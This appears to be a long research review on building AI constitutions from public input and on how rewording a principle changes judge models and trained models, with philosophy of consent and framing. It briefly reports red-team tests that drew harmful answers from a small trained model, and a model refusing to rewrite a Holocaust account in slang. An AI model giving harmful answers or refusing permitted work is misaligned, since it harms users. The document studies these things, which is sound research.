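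Inverse constitutional AI, a method developed by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, has this problem. It reverses constitutional AI, which uses principles to choose between answers, by inferring principles from people's choices. As Bell and colleagues describe it, a language model guesses principles that could explain each choice. An algorithm groups similar guesses and picks one at random from each group. The method then scores these principles by how well they predict choices across the dataset. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the data equally well, so they can't claim to recover the principles people actually used.

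Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" An annotator compares two polite requests for clarification and prefers the longer one. The annotator's explanation is mostly about tone. The shorter answer includes a request to rephrase the question in English, which strikes the annotator as dismissive. From the ranking alone, a model could easily infer that people want more detail.

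### What people's reasons add

Bell and colleagues designed Grounded Constitutional AI to use explanations like this one. Survey answers supply half of the principles, and the other half come from reasons that annotators gave for preferring one answer to another. A language model turns these reasons into principles much as it does the survey answers, then applies each principle to the annotators' choices, which gives it a score:

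score = correct predictions / (relevant choices + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalizes principles that seldom apply. A principle that predicts 9 of 10 relevant choices scores 9/19, or 0.47, while one that predicts 80 of 100 scores 80/109, or 0.73. A principle about a rare but serious danger could therefore score lower than one about keeping paragraphs tidy. Reasons improve the list of candidate principles, but selection still depends on how well each one predicts choices, so two principles that make the same predictions tie.

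To evaluate the method, Bell and colleagues recruited 101 new participants. Of these, 51 compared a ten-principle grounded constitution with one of the same length from the inverse method. They preferred the grounded constitution by 41 to 10 for themselves, and by 40 to 10, with one tie, as a set of rules for AI used by the US population. The other 50 rated single principles from both constitutions. Their support for the two sets did not differ significantly, but they rated the principles from the inverse method higher on fairness (4.33 compared with 4.08 out of 5).

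The grounded constitution probably won more because of the survey answers than because of the reasons. The inverse method had no survey answers to work from, and nearly all of its principles were about clarity, detail and tone. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the grounded constitution. Annotators had little reason to raise these concerns, because the models they were rating already behaved fairly well. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7 percent of their reasons, compared with 11.5 percent of the survey answers. A better test of the value of reasons would give both methods the same data, except that one would not get the reasons.

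The difference between the constitutions also seems to have affected behavior. Bell and colleagues trained one small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of answers from the model trained on the inverse method's principles and 11 percent of answers from the other model.

Even detailed criteria written for a single prompt predict people's choices only moderately well. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, including 297 newcomers, rank new answers to 140 of the original prompts. The answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria won a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the order of about 75 percent of pairs. Some of the errors in predicting individuals are unavoidable, because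 no single score can match people who disagree.

Hitzig and colleagues also edited the criteria, much as the organizers of the 2023 vote had edited statements. For a shorter version of the dataset, language models and human reviewers reworded and merged the criteria and kept at most four per prompt. One prompt came from a manager who considered women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them. Under the full list of criteria, the model should avoid "endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes", but under the short list it should "challenge" them. The new wording is stronger because a model can avoid endorsing or repeating a stereotype without objecting to it. The change may have come from merging that criterion with another about dispelling "antiquated ideas", but nobody had rated the new wording.

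### Public objectives and expert rules

Someone who chooses between two answers is often making a prediction as well as expressing a value. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who is comparing answers to a person in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may pick the answer that makes survival less likely. Her choice would then be a poor guide to what she wants.

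Konya and colleagues express this as a sum over objectives j, such as the person's survival:

support for an answer ≈ Σⱼ (value of objective j) × (expected change in the chance of achieving j)

Rankings of answers and votes on detailed rules mix what people value with their beliefs about how to achieve it. Chain of Alignment separates the two by asking the public which objectives they value and experts which rules would achieve them.

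Konya and colleagues tried this for three kinds of mental health request, from factual questions to emergencies. In online discussions, about 300 Americans contributed more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into objectives, and seven mental health experts improved the wording. About 300 other people then voted on the new text. An objective passed if it was supported by more than 75 percent of all voters and more than 66 percent of those in every demographic group. Support for each complete set was between 96 and 98 percent.

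The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request. For example, one objective was for users to avoid impulsive actions, and a matching rule barred the model from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions. Several experts judged how each rule would affect each objective. A rule's score was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged across the objectives. The mean score was 0.35, the score a rule would get if 45 percent expected it to help and 10 percent expected it to hurt.

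GPT-4o graded 65 answers by how well they followed the rules, and experts graded the same answers by how well they served the objectives. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o's grades would rank an answer that the experts considered in line with the objectives above one that they did not about 96 percent of the time.

The second public vote is the best feature of this design, because people approved the objectives after the experts had edited them. The meaning of the near-unanimous support is less clear. An earlier project that asked the public about a mental health policy for AI got 76 percent support, and Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people no longer had to predict a policy's effects. But few people would oppose an objective such as helping users feel "validated and reassured", and respondents' tendency to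 agree may have raised the figure further.

The high correlation doesn't show that the public would approve of the rules either. Experts wrote the rules and graded the answers, so the result shows that the rules capture how experts understand the objectives. Voters may have a different idea of what it means to validate someone. The experts' scores also weighted all objectives equally, although voters had ranked them by importance. When a rule would comfort users but leave them less informed, which objective matters more is a question of values, and the public's ranking had no effect on the answer.

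Some evidence supports separating values from predictions. Before evaluating each rule against the objectives, the experts said whether they personally supported it. Their support had a slightly negative correlation (−0.17 on average) with how useful the rule later proved for grading answers. Their judgments of whether the rule would achieve the objectives correlated positively with its usefulness, at 0.23. Both correlations are weak and come from a small sample, but they suggest that even a specialist's first impression of a rule is a poor guide to what it will do.

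### Choosing between the routes

Rankings show people actual behavior and prevent acquiescence, since nobody can agree with everything while putting four answers in order. However, whoever chooses the prompts and answers also frames the question. If every answer about taxes is neutral, no ranking can show that people want the model to take a side, just as visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't ask for equal treatment. If the only blunt answer is also the only inaccurate one, people will appear to dislike bluntness. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the six ready-made criteria shown with each prompt may also have influenced the criteria participants wrote themselves.

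The risk of rewording also differs between the approaches. If a sentence from the 2023 vote is reworded, its endorsement may no longer apply. People never endorsed the rules inferred in OpenAI's study, so the only risk in rewording one is that it will fit their choices less well. OpenAI can check this by running the ranker again. In Chain of Alignment, experts can reword a rule as long as it still serves the objectives, but the public's votes apply only to the objectives as written.

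A developer can combine these methods. Rankings and reasons are good material for drafting rules, especially on subjects where people struggle to state a principle in advance. The developer could then show the public each draft, with a few answers that the rule would favor or reject, and ask for a vote.

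## How rewording a principle changes what a model does

People endorse a principle partly for the behavior they expect from it. Someone who votes for "AI should be respectful" may picture an assistant that doesn't sneer at people, and could fairly object if a reworded version produced an assistant that flatters people. So even when readers agree that two wordings mean the same thing, replacing one with the other can produce a model that behaves in ways the voters didn't endorse.

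### Where the wording enters

In Constitutional AI, the wording of a principle affects the finished model only through the judgments of other models. In the first stage, a critic model receives a prompt that contains the principle word for word. In the template that Bell and colleagues used, the critic has to identify problems with an answer "relative to this principle" and list the required changes. A model then revises the answer using a second prompt, which includes the critique but not the principle. If "most respectful" leads the critic to object to a blunt sentence, the reviser softens it, and the developer trains on the softened answer.

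In the second stage, the reward model learns from the probabilities the feedback model gives to the two answers, so a rewording matters to the extent that it changes those probabilities. If the frank answer to the user with the bad business plan gets 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another, the second wording makes the training signal slightly favor the flattering answer. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is just as large, although the signal still favors the frank answer.

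The wording of principles can also affect a model after training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for training a model to reason about whatever constitution it is given when it answers. Each training prompt comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so the model learns to apply principles in general. Edits to the constitution then take effect immediately, without retraining.

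### Styles of principle

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which styles of principle work best. They gathered 185 statements from Anthropic's constitution, the 2023 public vote, psychology and other sources, and used a language model to rewrite them all in the form "Choose the response that...". About one in nine of the results needed correcting by hand. They then had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply each principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had preferred one of two answers, choosing between the same two answers.

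The model made the same choice as people 57.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two of the researchers had labeled each principle as positive (what an answer should contain) or negative (what it should avoid). They had also labeled each as describing a trait, such as being reliable, or a behavior, such as not giving advice. The odds of a match were 1.27 times as high for positive principles as for negative ones, and 0.95 times as high for traits as for behaviors.

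Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the first result as a 27 percent higher likelihood, but the increase is in the odds, not the probability. If a negative principle matches 55 percent of choices, its odds are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55 for a positive principle, or a 61 percent chance of a match. The gap between positive and negative principles is therefore about six percentage points, and the gap between traits and behaviors is about one.

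The researchers compared different principles, not two versions of the same one, so neither gap is a wording effect. The lowest-scoring principles included those against giving financial advice and against forming a relationship with the user. These are irrelevant to most pairs of answers, so a model applying them can do little better than guess, and rewriting them in positive terms would probably not help.

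Principles about ethics and rights had matched people's choices best, but the pattern looked different after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles. A separate model then compared the trained model's answers to 300 requests with those of the model they started from, judging by one principle at a time. The trained model won 63 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62 percent on caution about medical advice, but only 34 percent on respect for human rights and 25 percent on putting humanity first.

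The researchers suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than broad ideals. But the worst result, 23 percent, was for a negatively framed principle about ethical sensitivity. The training conversations were also all about harmful requests, which may have made the model more cautious. However the principles were phrased, that caution would help the model avoid aggression and hurt it on friendliness, where it won 26 percent.

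The study suggests that a principle can describe what people like and still be hard to train into a model. It doesn't show that the public prefers positive wording, because the people in these datasets judged answers without seeing the principles.

According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, an earlier study by Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control over its behavior. An editor who replaces several specific principles with a general one may therefore lose some of the behavior people voted for.

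### One rule, several readings

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model applying a principle to a judge deciding a case. When a rule has several plausible readings, a judge can use earlier decisions and values such as fairness to choose between them. A feedback model given a one-line principle has much less to guide that choice.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much models differ in reading the same rule in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules beginning "Your response must", and had five judge models decide whether answers from real conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others about more than half of the answers. For a rule that answers must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, there was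 disagreement about 94 percent of them. Presumably the judges differed over answers that had nothing to do with the rule. A pancake recipe, for example, doesn't deny anyone's equality but doesn't clearly recognize it either, so judges could disagree about whether it complies.

In a second experiment, a language model rewrote five ambiguous rules so that different readings would lead to the same verdict. A single judge model applied each version using 12 methods adapted from legal interpretation, such as keeping to the ordinary meaning of the words or serving the rule's purpose. If a share q of the 12 readings find that an answer complies, their disagreement is:

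H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H is 0 when all 12 readings agree, 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows the average across 5,000 conversations.

| Original: "Your response must..." | Revision: "Your response must..." | Average H |
|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture", slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
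| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| "respect the right to freedom of thought" and other freedoms | "not contain any content that violates" it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 → 0.016 |

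Seven people compared the versions, and in each case most saw no substantial change of meaning. But the first revision changes the rule considerably. The pancake recipe satisfies the new version because it doesn't promote torture, but it does nothing to discourage torture. He and colleagues give the original and this revision as an example of a shift in meaning. Low disagreement also doesn't show that the new verdicts match the old ones, since a rule that every answer satisfied would have a disagreement score of 0.

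The human reviewers did catch worse failures. When another rewriting method turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", nearly all of them said the meaning had changed.

A developer can also keep the endorsed text unchanged and specify how to read it. When He and colleagues had all five judges use the same method of interpretation, the judges usually disagreed less. On the equality rule, treating the listed items as a complete list cut average disagreement from 0.81 to 0.55. But the best method varied by rule, and instructions for reading a rule can change its effects just as rewording it can.

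### Rules inside long documents

Today's specifications surround each rule with reasons, examples and exceptions, which might settle many of these differences but don't settle all of them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models the complete Model Spec and 5,000 answers to check against it. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the answers.

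In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang, and the model refused. One judge found the refusal compliant because the Model Spec allows polite pushback against requests that harm the user's interests, while another found a violation because users are allowed to have their own text transformed. The researchers had designed the requests to set values against each other, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests, and newer judges may also do better. Still, a developer who upgrades the feedback model could change how a rule works without changing its wording. The verdicts of OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker similarly depend partly on the model behind it.

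Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicts in the text itself. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model search for pairs of rules, at the same level of authority, that no single answer could satisfy. When they simply asked the model to report conflicts, it listed 221, and human reviewers confirmed three. They then required it to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It listed 13, and the reviewers confirmed five.

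In one confirmed conflict between rules, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favor of slavery. Under one rule, the model should clearly state that such human rights violations are wrong, but under another it should help with creative work without imposing a point of view.

Most of the false alarms came from reading two rules without the surrounding exceptions and examples. This is a good reason to doubt that findings about one-line principles apply to long documents, where an example further down the page may cancel the effect of a changed verb. But an edit that looks harmless in its own paragraph may conflict with a rule in another section. The full search cost about $56, so a developer could easily repeat it after each revision.

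### Comparing two wordings

A developer can test a rewording by having a judge model apply both versions to the same prompts and answers. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the developer also has to run the old wording twice:

excess changes = share changed (old vs. new) − share changed (old vs. old)

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used this method on models that read a safety policy and decide whether an AI agent acted safely. The paper counted a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six features of the policy, including its force, scope and exceptions.

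| Judge model | Changed between identical runs | Excess changes from equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would look almost as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash, because 7.9 percent of its verdicts changed, compared with 8.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy, which few editors would expect to have such an effect, produced an excess of 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

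Weng and colleagues also tried a deliberately more lenient policy, which changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Any such test needs this kind of control, because a judge that ignored the policy would also show no excess changes when the policy was reworded. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but this overstates their results, because the lenient policy had a far larger effect on every judge than the cosmetic changes did.

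The one large model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no more verdict changes than chance variation would explain, so the problem may shrink as judges improve. However, the researchers seem to have compared each reworded verdict with the majority of three earlier runs, while measuring chance variation between single runs. If a judge calls an answer safe 90 percent of the time, two single runs differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but a new run differs from the majority of three only about 12 percent of the time. Subtracting 18 percent instead of 12 could hide a small effect.

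Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran both wordings twice to separate the effect of rewording from the variation between repeated runs. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, rewording the instruction to the judge rather than a principle. When judges chose the better of two answers, as in Constitutional AI, rewording reduced agreement by 4.5 points more than repetition did. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, the loss was 18 points.

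Very noisy judges can look deceptively robust to rewording on this measure. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating to the same summary in 63.0 percent of identical runs and 62.8 percent of reworded ones. The two rates are nearly equal, but the ratings were too erratic to show whether the wording mattered. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard results from judges whose ratings match in less than 90 percent of identical runs.

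A developer could test the effect of rewording "AI should be respectful" by comparing two prompts. The first uses the template that Huang and colleagues considered, which asks for the response most consistent with the statement. The second says "Choose the response that is most respectful". Suppose that on 1,000 pairs of answers, the model's choice changes for 40 pairs when the first prompt is run twice, and for 90 when the second prompt replaces the first. Rewording then changes five percentage points more choices than rerunning does, with a margin of error of roughly two points. At 11,000 comparisons per principle, as in the original Constitutional AI, that difference would affect about 550 training examples.

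There is no agreed limit on how much change is acceptable. Weng and colleagues set their threshold at five points, and Bellibatlu and colleagues set theirs at two. Which verdicts change also matters. If the new wording mostly replaces frank answers with flattering ones, the people who voted for respect could reasonably object even to a small excess.

If a model already does what a principle requires on every test prompt, almost any rewording of the principle will look equivalent, even if it would change the model's behavior on other prompts. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were high from the start and barely moved, while scores for autonomy and justice changed more.

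Two constitutions with similar overall scores can still give different verdicts on individual cases, so the verdicts need to be compared too. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two constitutions that different models inferred from the same dataset of human choices. One emphasized empathy and relationships, while the other emphasized practical advice and managing the conversation. They predicted people's choices almost equally well, at 65.7 and 66.0 percent.

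Even if a judge gives identical verdicts under both wordings, this is evidence about the training signal, not the finished model. To check the model itself, the developer has to train one copy on each wording and compare their answers, using two copies trained on the same wording as a baseline. This costs much more, so it makes sense mainly for principles whose verdicts changed or whose subject is especially serious. For a document like Claude's Constitution, the developer should train each copy on the entire text, with only the edited passage differing. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to policies with hundreds of clauses.

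## When an endorsement carries over to new wording

Whether an endorsement carries over to new wording depends on what people approved, which could be the text itself, the aim behind it, or the behavior it leads to. A developer can therefore measure how much a rewording changes a model's behavior and still not know whether people who approved the old text have approved the new one.

### The text, the aim or the behavior

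On the strict view, an endorsement counts only for the exact text a person approved. The best argument for this comes from medical ethics. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people always consent to something under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically transfer to other descriptions, however closely related, or even to the logical implications or likely consequences of what they agreed to. For example, a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has consented to the test but not to receiving the bad news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise defines consent as agreement to an act "under a certain description".

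Philosophers call this property opacity, and other attitudes have it too. In an example from Fisher's *Description invariance* (2023), a history student admires the speeches of Cicero but not those of Tully, without realizing that both names belong to the same man. We can't replace "Cicero" with "Tully" when we say whom the student admires. People who vote for an AI principle also approve of something as the text describes it, though voting is a smaller matter than consenting to surgery because voters don't waive a right over their own bodies.

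The strict view is also easy to enforce. Anyone can compare two texts letter by letter, but a developer who decides whether two texts mean the same thing has a stake in the answer. The California Legislature's *AB 2946* (2006), a bill on petitions for ballot measures, came close to the strict view. Under the bill, officials and courts could excuse violations of the petition rules only if they were "nonsubstantive grammatical and spelling errors".

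The main objection to the strict view is that it demands more precision than approval ever has. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. Someone who approves "AI should be respectful" leaves thousands of cases open, and a developer can keep those exact words but interpret them in a way that person would reject. O'Neill's argument also doesn't fully support the strict view. On her account, people consent to the content of a sentence rather than its exact letters, so correcting a typo leaves their consent intact.

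On the purpose view, people endorse an aim and leave the phrasing to others. Courts have sometimes reasoned this way. In *United States v. House* (1985), two Americans charged with tax evasion argued that the Sixteenth Amendment, which allows the federal income tax, was invalid. According to their witness, only four states had quoted its text exactly when they ratified it. Other states had written "levy" instead of "lay" or "sources" instead of "source", or had changed the punctuation. The court rejected the argument because the defendants hadn't shown that these differences affected the meaning. It also relied on a 1913 government memorandum, which concluded that every legislature had clearly intended to ratify the amendment Congress proposed.

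A California case involved larger differences. More than 950,000 people signed petitions for Proposition 77, a plan to have judges redraw electoral districts. The promoters said they had accidentally sent the printer the wrong version. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Suit Could Kill Ballot Initiative* that the printed version differed in 11 places from the text the state attorney general had approved. The attorney general called the petitions "substantially different" and sued to keep the measure off the ballot. In *Costa v. Superior Court of Sacramento County* (2006), the state's supreme court held that the error did not justify keeping it off.

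Both cases are of limited help to a developer. The states made their mistakes while copying an official text, and the Constitution kept the official version. The signatures for Proposition 77 only put it on the ballot, and the Supreme Court of California issued its opinion after voters had defeated the measure. A developer who rewords a principle after the vote changes the text that will apply, and usually holds no second vote.

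The main objection to the purpose view is that a developer can stretch an aim more easily than a text. People who vote for respect may want AI to be polite, to accept their choices or to avoid talking down to them, and the developer gets to pick which of these they meant. Even a correct guess about what voters privately had in mind may be the wrong guide to what they endorsed. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of a homeowner who tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!", believing that the dog is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. The invitation still covers the Labrador, because the public meaning of the words outweighs the homeowner's private intention.

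On the behavior view, a principle is a means of getting the model to act in ways people approve of. Someone who voted for a principle about respect would therefore have little to complain about if a differently worded rule led to exactly the same answers. This view also explains why voters could object when a developer keeps the wording they endorsed but switches to a feedback model that interprets it differently.

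However, nobody can inspect everything a model might do. "AI should treat people of all races equally" and "AI should avoid answers about race that draw complaints" might produce the same answers to every test prompt. But the answers would differ if most of the complaints came from racists, and people who approved of equal treatment would have good reason to reject the other rule. The behavior view also makes endorsements short-lived, since each new model behaves somewhat differently.

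Dougherty's own account, as Woodard describes it, draws on all of these considerations. An act falls within someone's consent if the evidence sufficiently supports reading the consent as covering it. The evidence includes the words, conventions and context, as well as anything the person relying on the consent had a duty to find out, for instance by asking. The more harm a misunderstanding would do, the more evidence is needed. Woodard objects that this is very demanding and gives little guidance in real disputes, because the two sides will disagree about which reading is reasonable. A developer and its critics would disagree in the same way, so a developer needs more definite tests.

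### Why logical equivalence is not enough

By O'Neill's argument, someone who approves a rule hasn't automatically approved another rule that permits exactly the same conduct. For example, "The AI must answer at least 95 percent of harmless requests" and "The AI may refuse up to 5 percent of harmless requests" are equivalent if the AI either answers or refuses each request, but someone who approves one may not notice this. A developer could point it out, but the two sentences can also differ in what they suggest.

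In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie introduced the term "information equivalent" for two descriptions when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They argued that a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent. Many logically equivalent descriptions are not information equivalent. For example, people are more likely to call a cup filled to the halfway line "half empty" if it used to be full (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, 2025).

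A speaker's choice of words can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was impressive in other ways, even when its record was the same as a weak team's. A manager who thinks better of a team described by its successes is therefore using real evidence.

Voters can draw similar inferences from the wording of AI principles. "May refuse up to 5 percent" suggests that somebody wants more room to refuse, while "must answer at least 95 percent" suggests that somebody thinks models refuse too often. In a split ballot, the wording is assigned at random and so isn't evidence of either, but the respondents don't know that. If these inferences caused a gap in support, telling both groups how often current models refuse harmless requests should narrow it.

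Editors can't rule out such hints by rereading the two sentences. Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects* that readers can usually see whether two phrases are logically equivalent, but finding out whether the phrases carry the same information takes research on how people use them. Their evidence covers only descriptions of a single quality, such as a success rate. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established the same explanation for choices between gambles like the one in the disease problem.

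*Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022) defends some framing effects even when people know that both descriptions refer to the same thing. In the play by Aeschylus, Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. He would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his people, and would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational when a situation is so complex that no single description brings out every reason that matters.

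An AI principle can raise a milder version of this conflict. When an adult asks for help planning a dangerous solo climb, a model that helps is respecting their choice and also assisting someone who may die. A voter could have good reason both to approve a rule that mentions respecting the adult's choice and to reject one that mentions assisting someone who may die.

Critics doubt that this makes the preferences rational. Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, replies that Bermúdez's characters know the descriptions share an outcome, so their preferences can't be only about the descriptions. *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations* (2022) adds that rational people must weigh their reasons coherently as well as identify them. That seems right once a decision is due, because the model must either help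 with the climb or not. But a voter who is still torn hasn't approved both rules.

Bermúdez's argument does little to defend ordinary wording effects, though. It covers people who knowingly judge one thing in two ways, but each respondent in a split ballot sees only one wording. The argument matters more when someone compares both texts carefully and still approves only one, and the developer shouldn't dismiss that person as confused.

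### The case for description invariance

In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman described invariance as so basic that theorists of rational choice assume it without stating it. Fisher's reason for this is that a perfectly rational person who knows that Cicero is Tully can't rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's, because that would mean holding inconsistent views of one man.

Fisher allows an exception for people who don't know that two descriptions refer to the same thing, but only if they think the descriptions might refer to things that differ in some relevant way. The student who admires Cicero meets this condition. A shopper doesn't meet it if she rates the fit of a dress higher when the assistant calls it "the Givenchy one" instead of "the yellow one", because the brand isn't evidence of how well the dress fits.

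Invariance to wording also matters for public votes on AI principles. If rewording alone could legitimately change the result, whoever wrote the questions could choose the version that got the answer they wanted and present it as the public's view.

McKenzie and colleagues reply that invariance wrongly assumes that people can always rank their options. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind, so they could reasonably pay $15 for it one day and refuse the next. A voter may be just as undecided between candor and kindness, and then it isn't a mistake to answer differently when the wording changes. But if the wording decides the answer because the voter's values don't, a yes gives the developer only weak evidence of support for either text, including the one the voter saw.

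Kahneman and Tversky eventually left it to participants to judge whether the differences between two versions of a problem justified different choices, once they had considered both. They believed that people who saw the conflict in their answers wanted to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky reported only anecdotes. In 1993, Frisch asked people who had shown the framing effect whether the two versions should be treated alike, and between 47 and 69 percent said they should. Many of the others apparently saw no mistake in their answers.

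McKenzie and colleagues also had people rate how lean ground beef was when it was labeled "85% lean" and when it was labeled "15% fat". Forty-five percent gave different ratings. After seeing the descriptions together, only 15 percent of all participants changed an answer, and only 2 percent did so after reading arguments for and against rating both the same. On average, people who had given different ratings thought it was slightly reasonable to do so. Developers therefore can't assume that the public will consider two texts interchangeable just because the developers do.

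Fisher argues that asking people to compare two descriptions is a different task from asking them to judge one, and may lead them to interpret the words differently. Someone who sees "respectful" beside "most respectful" may notice a difference that would not occur to a voter who saw only one of them. So the developer also needs answers from people who have seen only the new wording.

### A three-part rule

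A developer may presume that an endorsement carries over to a new wording only if all of the following hold:

1. Informed readers who compare the texts see no change in what the principle requires.
2. Support does not fall by more than a margin that the developer stated in advance.
3. The model's behavior does not change materially.

This rule combines the arguments about consent and framing, but none of these authors proposes it. It keeps the strict view's concern with content but doesn't require identical wording. Like the purpose view, it lets others phrase an aim, but it doesn't let them decide alone whether they have phrased it correctly. Like the behavior view, it requires looking at what the model does.

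The readers should come from the public whose support the developer claims, and none of them should have worked on the edit. To be informed, they need to see both texts, a few answers that would be favored or rejected under each, and the developer's reason for the change.

Careful readers can find differences that surveys and model tests miss. If "AI should keep what users tell it private" becomes "AI should keep what users tell it secure", nearly everyone may approve of both, and the model may answer every test prompt the same way under either wording. But a company can store conversations securely and still sell them to advertisers, which the original rule forbids.

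A survey can reveal a loss of support that readers wouldn't predict. Readers may agree that the two rules about refusing harmless requests mean the same thing, and a model may behave the same way under both, yet far fewer people might vote for the one that sounds like permission to refuse. The developer then can't cite the old approval figure for the new text, but restoring the old wording would solve the problem.

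Testing the model can reveal effects that nobody would find by reading the principle. In tests by Weng and colleagues, just moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed one judge model's verdicts more often than chance would explain.

How much support a new wording can acceptably lose depends partly on how far the original principle exceeded the threshold for adoption. If the organizers adopted everything above 70 percent, a principle that got 80 percent can lose five points and still qualify, but one that got 72 percent can't. The developer should also compare each new version with the text people voted on, not with the previous edit. Otherwise, five edits that each lowered support by four points would all pass a five-point limit, even though together they lowered it by 20 points.

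If all three conditions are met, the developer can say that the public as a group presumably supports the new wording. This doesn't show that any particular voter would approve it, because the new wording could lose some supporters and gain others without changing the total. The developer therefore can't say that the original voters approved the new wording.

A developer also can't skip these tests by publishing the new text and waiting for complaints. O'Neill warns that treating silence as consent could make people seem to agree to everything they haven't actively opposed. They may not have noticed the change, or may have decided that objecting wasn't worth the trouble.

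### Applying the rule to different rewordings

The table gives an initial answer on whether an endorsement carries over after each kind of change. Where the answer is no, the developer should treat the new text as something people haven't yet approved.

| Change | Example | Presume carry-over? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or format | "respect peoples privacy" → "respect people's privacy" | Yes |
| Synonym | "assist users in danger" → "help users in danger" | Yes, after testing |
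| Positive to negative | "tell users the truth" → "do not lie to users" | No |
| Stronger or weaker duty | "must warn users of risks" → "may warn users of risks" | No |
| Standard to maximum | "answers should be short" → "choose the shortest answer" | No |
| Wider scope | "do not insult users" → "do not insult anyone" | No |
| Narrower scope | "do not insult politicians" → "do not insult government ministers" | No |
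| New exception or priority | "keep secrets" → "keep secrets unless a life is at risk" | Only if readers had taken it for granted |
| Merging | "be kind" and "be honest" → "be kind and honest" | Only if the parts can't conflict |
| Splitting | "give medical facts and advise seeing a doctor" → two separate rules | Only if neither part limits the other |
| Translation | English "be fair" → German "gerecht sein" | Only after testing in German |

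For a missing apostrophe, one careful reading is enough, and a survey would waste money. But punctuation sometimes changes the meaning. Adding a comma after "users" in "Protect users who are vulnerable" makes it cover all users instead of only some. Layout changes are worth a quick check with a judge model, since moving a clause can affect a model even when it makes no difference to a human reader.

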